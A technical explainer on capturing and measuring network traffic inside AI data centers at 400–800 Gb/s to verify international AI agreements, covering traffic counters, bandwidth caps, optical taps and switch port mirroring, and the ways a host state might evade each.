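# Capturing network traffic in AI clusters at 400 to 800 Gb/s for treaty verification

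## AI cluster networks and the places where traffic can be observed

Capturing network traffic for treaty verification means recording the data that the chips in an AI data center send one another, or measurements of that data, as evidence of whether a state is keeping an international agreement on AI. The approach depends on how companies train large models, which is by running one program across thousands of accelerators connected by cables and switches. Accelerators are processors specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks (most are graphics processing units, or GPUs), and a single one is far too small to train a large model. The accelerators have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so a large training run produces heavy network traffic whether or not its operator reports the run.

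These links carry 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction, which is 50 or 100 gigabytes per second. A large site has many thousands of them.

### The host and the verifier

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the research organization RAND, describe the setting in detail. The host is the state or company whose data centers are under scrutiny (many papers call it the Prover). The verifier is the party checking that the host keeps the agreement. The host first declares, confidentially, which large clusters it owns and what it has run on them, down to the training data, the code and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The verifier does not take this on trust and has to establish that:

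- the declared work really took place as described;
- the declared work complied with the rules;
- no large undeclared work ran on the declared clusters;
- the host has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

Network capture is relevant to the first and third of these, because recorded traffic can be inconsistent with the declared job or reveal a second job running beside it. It cannot find a hidden data center, since nobody would have installed a recorder there. For that, Baker and colleagues look to other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They also limit the problem to large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This makes verification much easier, because a capture scheme can miss a good deal of small activity and still make a violation on that scale hard to hide.

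The host, for its part, worries that a monitoring device could be used for sabotage, or for espionage, since traffic inside a cluster contains pieces of model weights, training data and users' prompts. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet one simple, open device design and that the host be allowed to physically restrict what leaves the devices. Both sides could also guard a separate "trusted cluster" that analyzes the traffic and releases little more than a finding of compliance.

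Naci Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) describes a design that keeps most of the data out of the recorder. The recorder computes a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the data, and stores it with the time, while the host keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick a fingerprint and demand the data it was computed from, which the host supplies inside a secure facility. Altered data would not match the fingerprint. Cankaya assumes that both parties are highly capable adversaries who take part in the scheme while looking for ways around it.

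### Four networks

When deciding where to record data center traffic, it is more useful to distinguish four networks than to sort the traffic by direction, as engineers usually do. "North-south" traffic passes between the cluster and other systems, and "east-west" traffic passes between machines working on the same job.

The edge consists of the links between the data center and the outside world. These links carry users' requests, the model's answers, administrators' logins and the commands that start jobs. Their total bandwidth can be small. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a reference design for clusters of up to 576 servers with eight GPUs each, recommends at least two 100 Gb/s links to the customer's network. A single GPU can have more bandwidth than that inside the data center. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* lists four 800 Gb/s network cards for every four GPUs in its GB300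 racks.

The storage fabric connects the servers to file storage. Servers read training data over it and write checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model that operators save in case of a crash. Servers also load a finished model's weights over it before answering users. Traffic recorded here would therefore show which datasets and models a cluster had used, but not what it computed with them.

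The compute fabric carries traffic between accelerators in different servers or racks. This traffic depends on how the operator has divided the work. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods. Under data parallelism, several groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. After each step they combine their gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, in an exchange about as large as the model. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different accelerators, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within one layer, so the accelerators must exchange results several times per layer. Engineers usually keep tensor-parallel traffic on the fastest links available.

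Those links form the scale-up network, which joins accelerators within a server or rack, usually over copper. NVIDIA's version is NVLink. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack in which 18 switch chips connect 72 GPUs, giving each GPU up to 1.8 terabytes per second. That is 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, nine times the bandwidth of the GPU's 800 Gb/s network card.

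Scale-up networks are also getting larger. According to *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026), NVIDIA's have grown from 8 to 72 GPUs, with plans for 1,152, and Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 accelerators. A scale-up network can also span racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster in which cables between racks join two groups of 36 GPUs into one of 72. Larger scale-up networks let an operator keep more of a job's traffic off the compute fabric, where recorders on that fabric can't capture it.

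Real sites do not always keep the four networks separate. In one of NVIDIA's designs, a single front-end network serves both storage and outside access, and a slow management network, at 1 Gb/s per tray of GPUs, is used to configure the equipment. In the other design, NVIDIA runs the everyday and emergency management networks over the same physical switches and separates them in software. Cankaya points out that physical separation would make the verifier's work easier, since the position of a cable is better evidence of where data went than the address in a packet. Where networks share switches, the verifier has to find every path between them and make sure each has a recorder.

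### Switches, InfiniBand and RDMA

The compute fabric has two or more tiers of switches. Leaf switches connect to the servers, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to each other. Operators add capacity in scalable units, which are repeated blocks of servers and switches. A common unit, which Cankaya uses as a worked example, has 32 servers and 256 GPUs.

Packets go up through the levels of switches only as far as needed to reach their destination. In NVIDIA's design, a unit has 72 servers, and GPUs in the same position in different servers within a unit can reach each other in one hop. Traffic crosses the spine switches only when it moves between units or between positions, so a recorder on the cables between the leaf and spine switches would miss all traffic that goes no higher than the leaf. More generally, according to Cankaya, recording on every link at one level captures the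 traffic at that level and any traffic on its way to higher levels, but can miss traffic that stays below.

Newer designs also spread traffic across parallel networks. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes splitting each 800 Gb/s network card into four 200 Gb/s connections, each leading to a separate network, or "plane". The card chooses a plane for each packet. If the load is evenly balanced, a recorder on one plane would capture about a quarter of the packets in any transfer.

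Where traffic can be observed also depends on how data enters the network. On an ordinary server, the operating system copies outgoing data, wraps it in packets and hands it to the network card, and monitoring software on the server can record it along the way. This process is too slow at hundreds of gigabits per second, so AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data straight from one machine's memory to another's. GPUDirect RDMA extends this by letting the card read the GPU's memory. Because the server's operating system does not handle the data, ordinary capture software running on it cannot record the traffic. A verifier has to capture it in the card, in the switch or on the cable between them.

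Most AI clusters use either InfiniBand or RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). InfiniBand has its own cards, cables and switches, and supports RDMA natively. The second version of RoCE carries RDMA messages inside the same kind of packets that internet traffic uses. Khashab and colleagues call RoCE the dominant choice in Ethernet-based AI clusters, and NVIDIA sells its compute fabric with either technology.

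Standard packet-inspection tools can often read RoCE traffic, as Avesani and colleagues note, whereas NVLink is proprietary and hard to inspect without special hardware support. InfiniBand has a feature called SHARP, which *ScaleAcross* (2026) credits with much of InfiniBand's performance. SHARP lets switches combine data from several accelerators in transit. A switch may then output a sum of its inputs, and a recorder downstream would not capture the separate contributions.

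### How a 400 or 800 Gb/s link works

A 400 or 800 Gb/s link consists of parallel lanes, most often of 100 Gb/s each. Each lane uses PAM4 signaling, in which the light (or voltage, on copper) takes one of four levels. Each symbol therefore carries two bits, compared with one in the older two-level signaling (Nowell and Roberts, 2026, *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*). Because the four levels are closer together, noise more easily turns one into another, so every such link relies on error correction. The closer spacing also reduces how much light a monitoring device can divert without disrupting the link.

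The lanes run over one of two kinds of glass fiber. Multimode fiber has a core about 50 micrometers wide, works with inexpensive lasers and suits short distances. Single-mode fiber has a core about 9 micrometers wide, which leaves the light only one path, and carries signals much farther. A plug-in module at each end converts between electrical and optical signals, and the module's name indicates the arrangement of lanes and fiber.

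| Module | Fiber | Lanes in each direction | Fibers per link | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400G SR8 | Multimode | 8 × 50 Gb/s | 16 | 100 m |
| 400G DR4 | Single-mode | 4 × 100 Gb/s | 8 | 500 m |
| 400G FR4 | Single-mode | 4 × 100 Gb/s, as four colors of light on one fiber | 2 | 2 km |
| 800G DR8 | Single-mode | 8 × 100 Gb/s | 16 | 500 m |

The SR8 figures follow the standard from the engineering body IEEE (2020), and the DR4 and FR4 figures come from the equipment maker Juniper. Operators often use an 800 Gb/s module as two independent 400 Gb/s links instead of one link, and a recorder has to be set up for whichever arrangement is in use.

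Anyone hoping to save money by recording one lane of a link will be disappointed, for reasons that Ethernet Technology Consortium's *800G Specification* (2020) makes clear. The sender cuts the data into small blocks and deals them alternately to two 400 Gb/s halves. Each half adds error correction: for every 514 ten-bit symbols of data it appends 30 more, making a codeword of 544. It then deals the symbols out over 16 logical lanes. Finally the sender merges the 32 logical lanes, four at a time, into eight physical ones. The physical lanes run slightly faster than their nominal speed to make room for the additions:

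800 × (257/256) × (544/514) = 850 Gb/s = 8 × 106.25 Gb/s

The first fraction is the overhead of an earlier encoding step, and the second is the overhead of error correction. The receiver must use markers in each logical lane to align the lanes and put them back in order before it can recover any data.

If a monitor receives only seven of the eight lanes, it lacks on average 68 of the 544 symbols in each codeword. The code can repair 15 damaged symbols, or 30 that are missing from known positions, so the monitor can decode essentially nothing. To record both directions of a DR4 link, a verifier needs a splitter on each of the eight fibers. An FR4 link needs only two splitters, because its four lanes in each direction share a fiber.

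The next generation of Ethernet doubles the lane speed to 200 Gb/s and the link speed to 1.6 Tb/s. Electronic Design's *2026 Ethernet Forecast* expected switches at that speed to ship in volume during 2026, and Nowell and Roberts cite a market forecast that most switch ports in AI back-end networks will run at 1.6 Tb/s in 2027. The standard for 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet was still going through ballots in August 2026, according to results that John D'Ambrosia (2026) sent to an IEEE mailing list. Clusters may well use faster links by the time states have agreed to install a capture system designed for 800 Gb/s.

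### Four views on where to capture

One view is that the verifier should use the operator's own equipment. Network cards and switches already count traffic, and many can also copy packets or report measurements of them. Operators depend on these data to keep their clusters running. Khashab and colleagues, for example, describe using high-frequency telemetry to locate faults. This approach would need little new hardware, but the host would control the devices that produce the evidence.

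A second group would place optical taps inside the cluster. These unpowered splitters divert part of the light in a fiber to a separate monitoring receiver. Baker and colleagues describe broadly similar devices that would log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or perhaps individual chips. They think some versions could be added to existing clusters.

Other proposals would monitor traffic at the edge of the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an early example, briefly suggests joint monitoring of traffic in and out of data centers to reduce the risk that someone improperly moves model weights. Cankaya argues that if the facility has no other connection to the outside, every instruction to the accelerators and every result has to cross the edge, so perfect capture there would in principle make all other taps unnecessary.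 Perfect capture is hard to achieve, because a host could hide messages in packet timing or little-used header fields.

The fourth view is that some traffic is accessible only with the help of chip vendors, because copper links carry no light to split. Cankaya considers two modifications that vendors could make. One is a scale-up switch chip that copies a sample of the data passing through it, and the other is a retimer (a chip that cleans up a signal partway along a wire) with an added output for monitoring.

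These positions are compatible, and several authors hold more than one. Baker and colleagues want largely independent layers of verification, so that defeating one does not defeat the rest. Cankaya would tap the edge first, then the storage fabric, and then randomly sample the optical parts of the compute fabric, relying on vendors for the copper parts. Cankaya also expects the edge and storage taps to become more important as scale-up networks grow and more of the traffic between accelerators never travels over fiber.

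## The case for reading counters in network cards and switches

The cheapest proposal for verification is to collect the traffic counts that every port in an AI cluster already keeps. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that engineers could deploy the software in a couple of person-weeks without buying hardware. Byte totals contain no prompts, training data or model weights, which removes much of the host's worry about espionage, although they could still reveal something about the models a cluster is running. The reasoning is also easy to explain to non-technical people. Training a large model takes far more traffic between servers than answering users' requests does, so servers that exchange little data are probably not training one together.

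### What cards and switches count

Network cards and switch chips count traffic in hardware. For InfiniBand ports, NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields* lists counters for bytes and packets sent and received, packets that arrived with errors, packets the port discarded because it was down or congested, and time the port spent waiting with data to send. A verifier would mainly want the byte totals. The other counters help to show whether a quiet link was idle, faulty or congested.

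A collector can poll the devices for their totals every few seconds or minutes. For network cards, *EROICA* (2025) names a vendor utility, mstflint, that gives access to byte and packet counts. Devices can also stream readings without being polled. NVIDIA's *Open Telemetry Export* describes how the company's Ethernet switches, from the Spectrum-2 generation onward, can stream port counters to an outside collector, which in principle could belong to the verifier.

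Operators already combine readings from different devices. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a language-model job kept losing bandwidth. Counters in the network cards showed that the cards were resending packets, and counters in the switches showed that the errors came from one port on a spine switch. Bandwidth recovered once engineers disabled that port.

Counters also cover RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system and any capture software that relies on it. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes how a program starts a transfer by writing the operation, the data's location and its size to a queue in memory, then writing to the network card's doorbell register. The card reads the queue entry, moves the data itself and posts a notice when it has finished. In newer software, the GPU fills the queue and writes to the doorbell without involving the server's processor. The card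 still sends every byte, so its counters go up.

Reading counters loses detail. According to Baydamirli and Unat, vendor profiling tools report totals for a whole network card and can't attribute them to a particular program or GPU. An undeclared job running on the same servers as a declared one would therefore show up only as a larger total. SigmaTrace recovers the detail of each transfer by intercepting the doorbell, and tracing processor-initiated transfers this way slowed a communication test on 128 GPUs by only 1.3%. But SigmaTrace is software that runs on the host's own servers, so the host could leave it out.

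### From counting traffic to limiting it

If low traffic is evidence that no large training run is taking place, the parties could also agree to keep traffic low. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a version of this called "Fixed Set", in which the chips in a small group, or pod, communicate with each other at full speed but have only a slow connection to chips outside it. The chips in a pod can run a model together, but the slow connections prevent many pods from training one efficiently.

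Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In data-parallel training, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each copy of the model sends and receives that much about every ten seconds, or more than 100 GB/s in each direction. To answer users, a group of 72 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, would need to send only about 1.4 MB/s, roughly 100,000 times less.

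The case for reading counters applies only to traffic between pods. Within a pod, both training and inference split the model across accelerators that communicate heavily, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that bandwidth inside servers is a useful way to tell them apart.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates bandwidth limits as speculative if manufacturers have to build them into chips, but feasible in the near term if the data center imposes them with outside equipment. It found no quantitative analysis of what limit would block frontier training but still permit legitimate work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published some measurements in July 2026.

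### The two-server experiment

They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server exported its traffic counts to a database every 15 seconds. Most of their graphs show five-minute averages.

The training jobs fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. Both jobs split the parameters across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters and gradients at every step. For comparison, the researchers ran models that generated text, images and short videos in response to a steady flow of requests.

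| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Near zero, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Bursts of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |

Another of their graphs shows training nearer 1 GB/s, which is still 100,000 times the inference figure. They chose one alert for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. A hard cap of 1 MB/s would also have kept the training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the limit too, so a real scheme would need to make an exception for it, perhaps with the weights first passing through a server that the verifier trusts.

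The low-communication run deliberately tried to evade detection by using DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally combines its changes with the others', in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the spikes were still far above 1 MB/s and triggered the alert.

A host that sent updates more slowly might have avoided detection. One exchange of updates for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the servers spread it over a little more than eight hours, they would stay under both alerts. The experiment did not test whether training would still work well with such infrequent exchanges. The limits constrain large models much more. At 2 GB an hour, one exchange for DeepSeek-R1 would take four weeks. Compression would shorten that, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute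 Governance* (2025) predicts that progress in distributed training will quickly weaken such limits. It recommends using them only alongside methods that track total computation.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their setup bore little resemblance to a production cluster. It had four GPUs, small models, no NVLink and no RDMA, so they did not test whether their program would count RDMA traffic correctly. The text model ran on a single server, whereas companies often spread a large model over many. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights. Either might produce much less traffic than the training they measured.

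They also call their own implementation "trivially spoofable". The verifier supplies the monitoring program, but the program runs on the host's servers, and the host has to attest that it covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. Special security hardware could strengthen that attestation. They offer the software version as a confidence-building measure within one country and say it would not withstand a state adversary. The experiment is good evidence that genuine counts can separate ordinary training from ordinary inference, but other safeguards would have to establish that the counts are genuine.

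### Bursts that last milliseconds

Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that the training traffic in the experiment was a series of bursts close to the full speed of the link, although it looked like a flat line at about 2 GB/s. The link could carry 12.5 GB/s, so full-speed bursts filling about a sixth of the time would produce that average.

Byte counters are cumulative, so the difference between two readings includes everything sent between them, however brief the burst. The verifier loses only the timing. Alerts that depend on a momentary rate are less reliable. The researchers acknowledge that a host could time its traffic to fall between their 15-second checks, although the hourly total would eventually reveal it. A hard cap does not have this weakness because it acts on the traffic itself.

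Even operators with no adversary have to compromise when choosing the interval. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes software that measures each RDMA card's bandwidth at microsecond scale. Averaging over too long an interval smooths out real faults. To avoid false alarms, the software reports a fault only if bandwidth falls by more than half and the backlog of unsent data exceeds twice its previous maximum.

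Switches can now take readings much more often. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* describes a feature of its Spectrum-4 and later Ethernet switches that samples byte counts, packet counts and queue lengths every 100 to 12,750 microseconds, with a default of 5,000. An 800 Gb/s link can carry at most 10 MB in one direction in 100 microseconds, compared with 1.5 TB in 15 seconds. Readings this frequent would show when each burst began and how long it lasted, and a verifier could compare that timing with the declared job. NVIDIA recommends synchronizing switch clocks with the Precision Time Protocol, which is accurate to about a microsecond, so that readings from different switches can be lined up.

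The feature is a diagnostic tool, though, and would need changes before it could monitor a cluster for months. A streaming session lasts an hour at most, after which someone has to switch it off and on again. Streaming also does not work on eight-lane ports, the full-width configuration on a Spectrum-4 switch, so the operator has to split them into smaller ports. Sampling one counter on one port every 100 microseconds can produce 90 MB in ten seconds, or nearly 800 GB a day before compression. Sampling at the default interval would cut this to about 16 GB a day. A verifier might reasonably use slow cumulative counts all the time and fast sampling for short, unannounced periods.

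### A limit for production racks

The 1 MB/s threshold can't carry over unchanged to larger machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 MB/s for its text alone.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit for a pod of that size, one NVIDIA GB200 rack. Lucid estimates that requests containing many images could bring in 30 to 60 MB/s, and it recommends a cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Pods could not contact each other directly. A router would assign all requests to pods at random, so that a host could not easily use requests to pass training data to a chosen pod. Web searches and other tools would have to run outside the pods, which Lucid considers the heaviest burden on developers.

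The design aims to stop the training of models about ten times larger than today's frontier models, which Lucid assumes have 6 trillion parameters. Training a model of 60 trillion would require about 480 TB of memory, spread over at least 16 pods with 30.5 TB each. Every token's intermediate results would then have to cross the capped links between pods, forward and back. Lucid estimates the resulting slowdown as:

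slowdown ≥ T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × C)

Here T is the number of tokens per second that a pod could process without the cap (12,000), S is the number of stages the model is divided into (16), and b is the data sent per token at each crossing (8,000 bytes after fourfold compression). C is the cap (125 million bytes per second), and f is the chance that a randomly routed message reaches a pod holding the right stage (1/16). The result is about 370, so a three-month run would take about 90 years on the same hardware.

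The penalty depends heavily on the random routing. It could fall to about 25 if the host could put all the pods that hold one stage behind the same router, so Lucid wants an auditor to control the assignment and reshuffle it periodically. A cap of 10 Gb/s would divide every estimate by ten. Lucid produced the estimates with an AI research tool and has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

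Smaller models are a more serious gap. Lucid estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 would need about 5.4 TB of memory, which fits in a single pod. Many pods could each train a copy and combine their updates using a method like DiLoCo. At 125 MB/s, one uncompressed exchange would take about three hours instead of four weeks. Lucid excludes models that fit in one pod from its analysis but maintains that the cap would still prevent them from scaling efficiently across pods. That seems doubtful if the host is willing to synchronize only a few times a day.

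### Moving the measurement off the server

The monitoring program in the two-server experiment ran on the machines it was supposed to check. A data processing unit (DPU) offers some separation. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes it as a programmable network processor, with its own cores and memory, that sits between the network and the server's main processor. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes a service that collects traffic counters and a dashboard that runs on the DPU.

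According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the removable servers in a rack. Software running only on the server could not lift such a limit, although a host with physical access might still reprogram or bypass the DPU. Speed should be less of an obstacle for limiting traffic than for recording it. When Amodo tried to fingerprint all the data on a 400 Gb/s DPU, throughput reached about 162 Gb/s. A limiter does not have to fingerprint anything, and under a cap like Lucid's it would let through only 1 Gb/s.

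A harder problem is that, in the rack design that NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* describes, a limiter on the existing DPU would leave the compute fabric at full speed. Each tray has one DPU, which carries storage and management traffic, and the compute fabric uses separate network cards. The verifier would also have to disconnect those cards or put a limiter on each of their links.

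## Copying packets with switch port mirroring

Traffic counts can suggest that servers are training a model together, but the verifier needs some of the packets themselves to check which model it is and what data it is being trained on. Ethernet switches for data centers can usually copy packets through port mirroring, a built-in function that engineers use to investigate faults and intrusions. *Duplicate detection methodology for IP network traffic analysis* (2013) described port mirroring as the most common way to capture traffic on Ethernet networks.

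### How a switch copies a packet

An administrator chooses which ports to monitor and in which direction. Ingress mirroring copies packets that enter the switch through a port, and egress mirroring copies packets that leave through it. When a packet matches these choices, the switch chip marks it for copying. The original continues to its destination, and the copy joins the queue for a separate mirror port, which leads to a recorder. NVIDIA's *SPAN and ERSPAN*, which covers the company's Ethernet switches, calls this feature SPAN, short for Cisco's name, Switched Port Analyzer. An engineer can set up mirroring with four commands.

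With ERSPAN (encapsulated remote SPAN), the switch can send copies to a recorder elsewhere by wrapping each one in a new packet addressed to that recorder. NVIDIA's format puts three headers in front of the copy: an Ethernet header for the next hop, an IP header with the recorder's address, and a GRE header, which indicates that another packet follows. Other switches forward the outer packet like any other, and the recorder removes the extra headers. On NVIDIA's switches, the copies have to leave through an ordinary data port, not the management port, so they compete for bandwidth with the cluster's own traffic unless the operator sets aside links for them.

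The copies are not always exact records. When an NVIDIA switch mirrors outgoing packets, the copies show them as they arrived, before the switch determined where to send them. IP Infusion's *Traffic Mirroring using ERSPAN* describes an additional ERSPAN header, which can hold details such as the packet's direction. According to Extreme Networks' *Considerations for SLX 9740/Extreme 8820 devices*, those two models can record the direction wrongly if copies of incoming and outgoing traffic go to the same collector. A verifier could allow for such inaccuracies, but would need to know the exact switch model and software version.

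### Filtering, truncation and sampling

Engineers rarely copy every packet. NVIDIA's filters can select packets by IP address, protocol, port number or the physical port where they arrived. RoCE packets all use UDP port 4791, so one rule can select a cluster's RDMA traffic. But a host could hide undeclared traffic from a verifier by disguising it so that it does not match the rule.

Truncation keeps only the start of each packet. One of NVIDIA's switch operating systems can cut copies to between 4 and 4,088 bytes, and another cuts them to 64. In a typical RoCE packet, the Ethernet, IP, UDP and main RDMA headers fill the first 54 bytes. A 64-byte copy would show which machines were communicating and the packet's place in the sequence, but almost none of the data. The verifier could not check this copy against a fingerprint of the full contents.

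Sampling copies about one packet in every N. Many switches support this through the sFlow standard, which sends the start of each sampled packet to a collector. Juniper's *tap aggregation for network observability* (2025) points out that sFlow can produce records of traffic that doesn't interest the user, whereas mirroring can send entire packets from selected flows. A verifier who does not know where a violation might occur would probably prefer indiscriminate sampling.

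Small samples can be surprisingly effective. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a formula for spot-checking fingerprints that applies equally well to packets. If a fraction p of packets belongs to an undeclared job, the chance that k random packets include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200 samples, the chance is 96%. A busy 800 Gb/s link carries about 24 million full-size packets per second in each direction, so copying one in 1,000 would produce 3,200 samples in about 0.13 seconds.

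Recognizing that a sampled packet belongs to an undeclared job is harder. A packet holds at most 4,096 bytes of a transfer that may be gigabytes long, and in an RDMA write only the first packet contains the memory address. Cankaya suggests that the host label every transfer with details such as the job, layer and training step, so that the verifier can recompute the data. If the label appeared only at the start of a transfer, most randomly sampled packets would lack it.

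Some switches can also copy packets that they are about to discard, a feature called mirror-on-drop. This could help explain why a packet recorded at one switch never reached the next. However, NVIDIA's monitoring of packets lost to full buffers uses one of the switch's few mirror destinations.

### Why a switch cannot mirror everything

An 800 Gb/s port can receive 800 Gb/s and send 800 Gb/s at the same time, so copying all its traffic takes up to 1.6 Tb/s. A mirror port of the same speed can send only 800 Gb/s, so each fully monitored port needs two mirror ports.

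A 51.2 Tb/s switch chip can support 64 ports at 800 Gb/s. Copying both directions of traffic on every production port would leave only 21 ports in production, with 42 others carrying copies. Many of the copies would be duplicates, because a packet that enters through one monitored port and leaves through another is copied twice. Copying only incoming packets avoids this duplication but still uses half the ports for copies.

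| What the switch copies at full load | Mirror ports | Production ports |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions on every production port | 42 | 21 |
| Incoming packets on every production port | 32 | 32 |
| Both directions on one production port | 2 | 62 |
| First 64 bytes of every incoming packet | 2 | 62 |
| One in 1,000 incoming packets, in full | 1 | 63 |

The row for 64-byte copies assumes that every packet carries 4,096 bytes of data, so each production port generates about 16 Gb/s of copies. Smaller packets would raise that rate. ERSPAN would too, because it adds at least 38 bytes to each copy.

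Nowell and Roberts show switch chips moving from 51.2 to 102.4 Tb/s. Faster switches do not solve the problem, though, because the production ports get faster along with the mirror ports.

Real switches have tighter limits than the table suggests. NVIDIA's Ethernet switches from the Spectrum-2 generation onward support four mirror destinations, or eight in a mode that can interrupt traffic when engineers change the filtering rules. Eight mirror ports at 800 Gb/s could carry 6.4 Tb/s, a seventh of what the other 56 ports can receive. Extreme Networks' two models support four mirroring sessions in hardware but reserve one.

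To copy every packet, a switch needs enough mirror ports to handle peak traffic, even though training traffic does not fill every link all the time. The bursts are close to full speed and often reach many ports at once, and the switch cannot store the excess for long. A switch chip typically has on the order of 100 MB of buffer memory for all its ports, and a single 800 Gb/s port can receive that much in a millisecond.

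### What happens under congestion

When more copies arrive than a mirror port can send, the switch discards some of them. NVIDIA states that it does not guarantee delivery. *Enabling efficient application monitoring in cloud data centers using SDN* (2019) explains that mirroring runs at low priority, so heavy traffic can degrade or even suspend it. *Leveraging SDN to Monitor Critical Infrastructure Networks in a Smarter Way* (2017) notes that ERSPAN copies can also be lost on the way to the collector. Congestion is most likely during the large exchanges that a verifier would most want to record.

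*Towards the Forensic Identification and Investigation of Cloud Hosted Servers* (2015) describes one remedy, which is to send copies to several mirror ports in turn. NVIDIA does not allow a mirroring source to have two destinations, so its switches could not use this method directly. Gaps in RDMA sequence numbers would show that copies were missing from a fully mirrored stream, but not whether congestion or tampering was responsible.

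Mirroring can also harm the cluster. NVIDIA warns that an overloaded mirror port may use up the buffers that production traffic needs, causing the switch to drop original packets. Nowell and Roberts rate the impact of packet loss as critical in AI back-end networks but low in traditional data centers, so an operator would have good reason to insist on a conservative limit on mirroring.

Even without congestion, a mirror omits the error-correction data, because the switch copies packets after decoding the signal. It also usually omits frames that arrived corrupted, because the switch has already discarded them. This matters little for finding undeclared training, since a discarded frame does not deliver data to another accelerator. Losing the original timing is more serious. Copies wait in their own queue and may come out with different gaps between them, which makes it harder to compare bursts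 with the declared job or to find messages hidden in packet timing.

### Ethernet and InfiniBand support

Current high-speed Ethernet switches support mirroring. NVIDIA supports it on Spectrum-2 and later switches, including its 400 and 800 Gb/s models, and NVIDIA's *Cumulus Linux 5.18 Release Notes* show that Cumulus Linux also runs on the newer Spectrum-6.

According to NVIDIA's support team, however, port mirroring is impossible on InfiniBand switches, both by design and under the InfiniBand specification. The team was replying to pbayyareddy, who had asked in *How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, how to copy traffic between ports on one of the company's 400 Gb/s InfiniBand switches. The newer 800 Gb/s models do not appear to have added mirroring, since the contents of NVIDIA's *NVOS User Manual for InfiniBand Switches* include telemetry,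 access control and diagnostics but not mirroring.

A verifier monitoring an InfiniBand cluster would have to capture packets in the network cards or on the cables. NVIDIA's *MLNX_OFED Software* includes a tool, ibdump, that records InfiniBand traffic entering and leaving the company's cards. Hintze (2021), in *InfiniBand Network Monitoring*, made traffic visible by running RoCE on an InfiniBand-capable card, in tests at up to 100 Gb/s, after earlier research had shown that common analysis tools could not monitor InfiniBand traffic effectively. Both methods capture packets on the host's own servers.

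### The case for mirroring in a treaty

For an Ethernet cluster, mirroring has practical advantages over optical taps. It takes no light out of the fiber, so engineers don't have to replace optical modules or recalculate how much signal a link can lose. The switch has already aligned the lanes and corrected errors, so the recorder receives complete packets. Once a recorder is in place, engineers can start capturing within minutes, which would suit a pilot project or an agreement that must take effect quickly.

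Mirroring also works on copper ports, because the switch chip can copy packets from copper as easily as from fiber. Many clusters connect servers to leaf switches with short copper cables, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Mirroring cannot capture NVLink traffic that stays within a rack, because that traffic never reaches an Ethernet switch.

Even so, no verification proposal appears to rely on port mirroring. Baker and colleagues include network switches among the devices a verifier could tap, but they would tap them with separate, tamper-evident hardware. Cankaya and colleagues would place taps at the edge of the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors slow connections between groups of chips, which inspectors can check physically.

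A modified scale-up switch chip, which Cankaya calls a "tapswitch", would in effect provide port mirroring for NVLink. The extra circuitry would take up little space and would not delay the original traffic, but the switch vendor would have to build it, with at least a year of lead time before manufacturing.

### Who controls the switch

The main objection is that the host configures the switch, so the host's administrators could narrow a filter, lower a sampling rate or turn mirroring off. Some gaps in the copied traffic would also have innocent explanations. For example, Extreme Networks' *Configuring Mirroring* notes that changing the settings temporarily stops copies of outgoing packets.

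Random inspection would also lose much of its value. If a verifier reserved two mirror ports on each switch and monitored one production port at a time, picking a new one at random every few seconds, the host's administrators could look up which port the switch was mirroring and keep undeclared traffic away from it.

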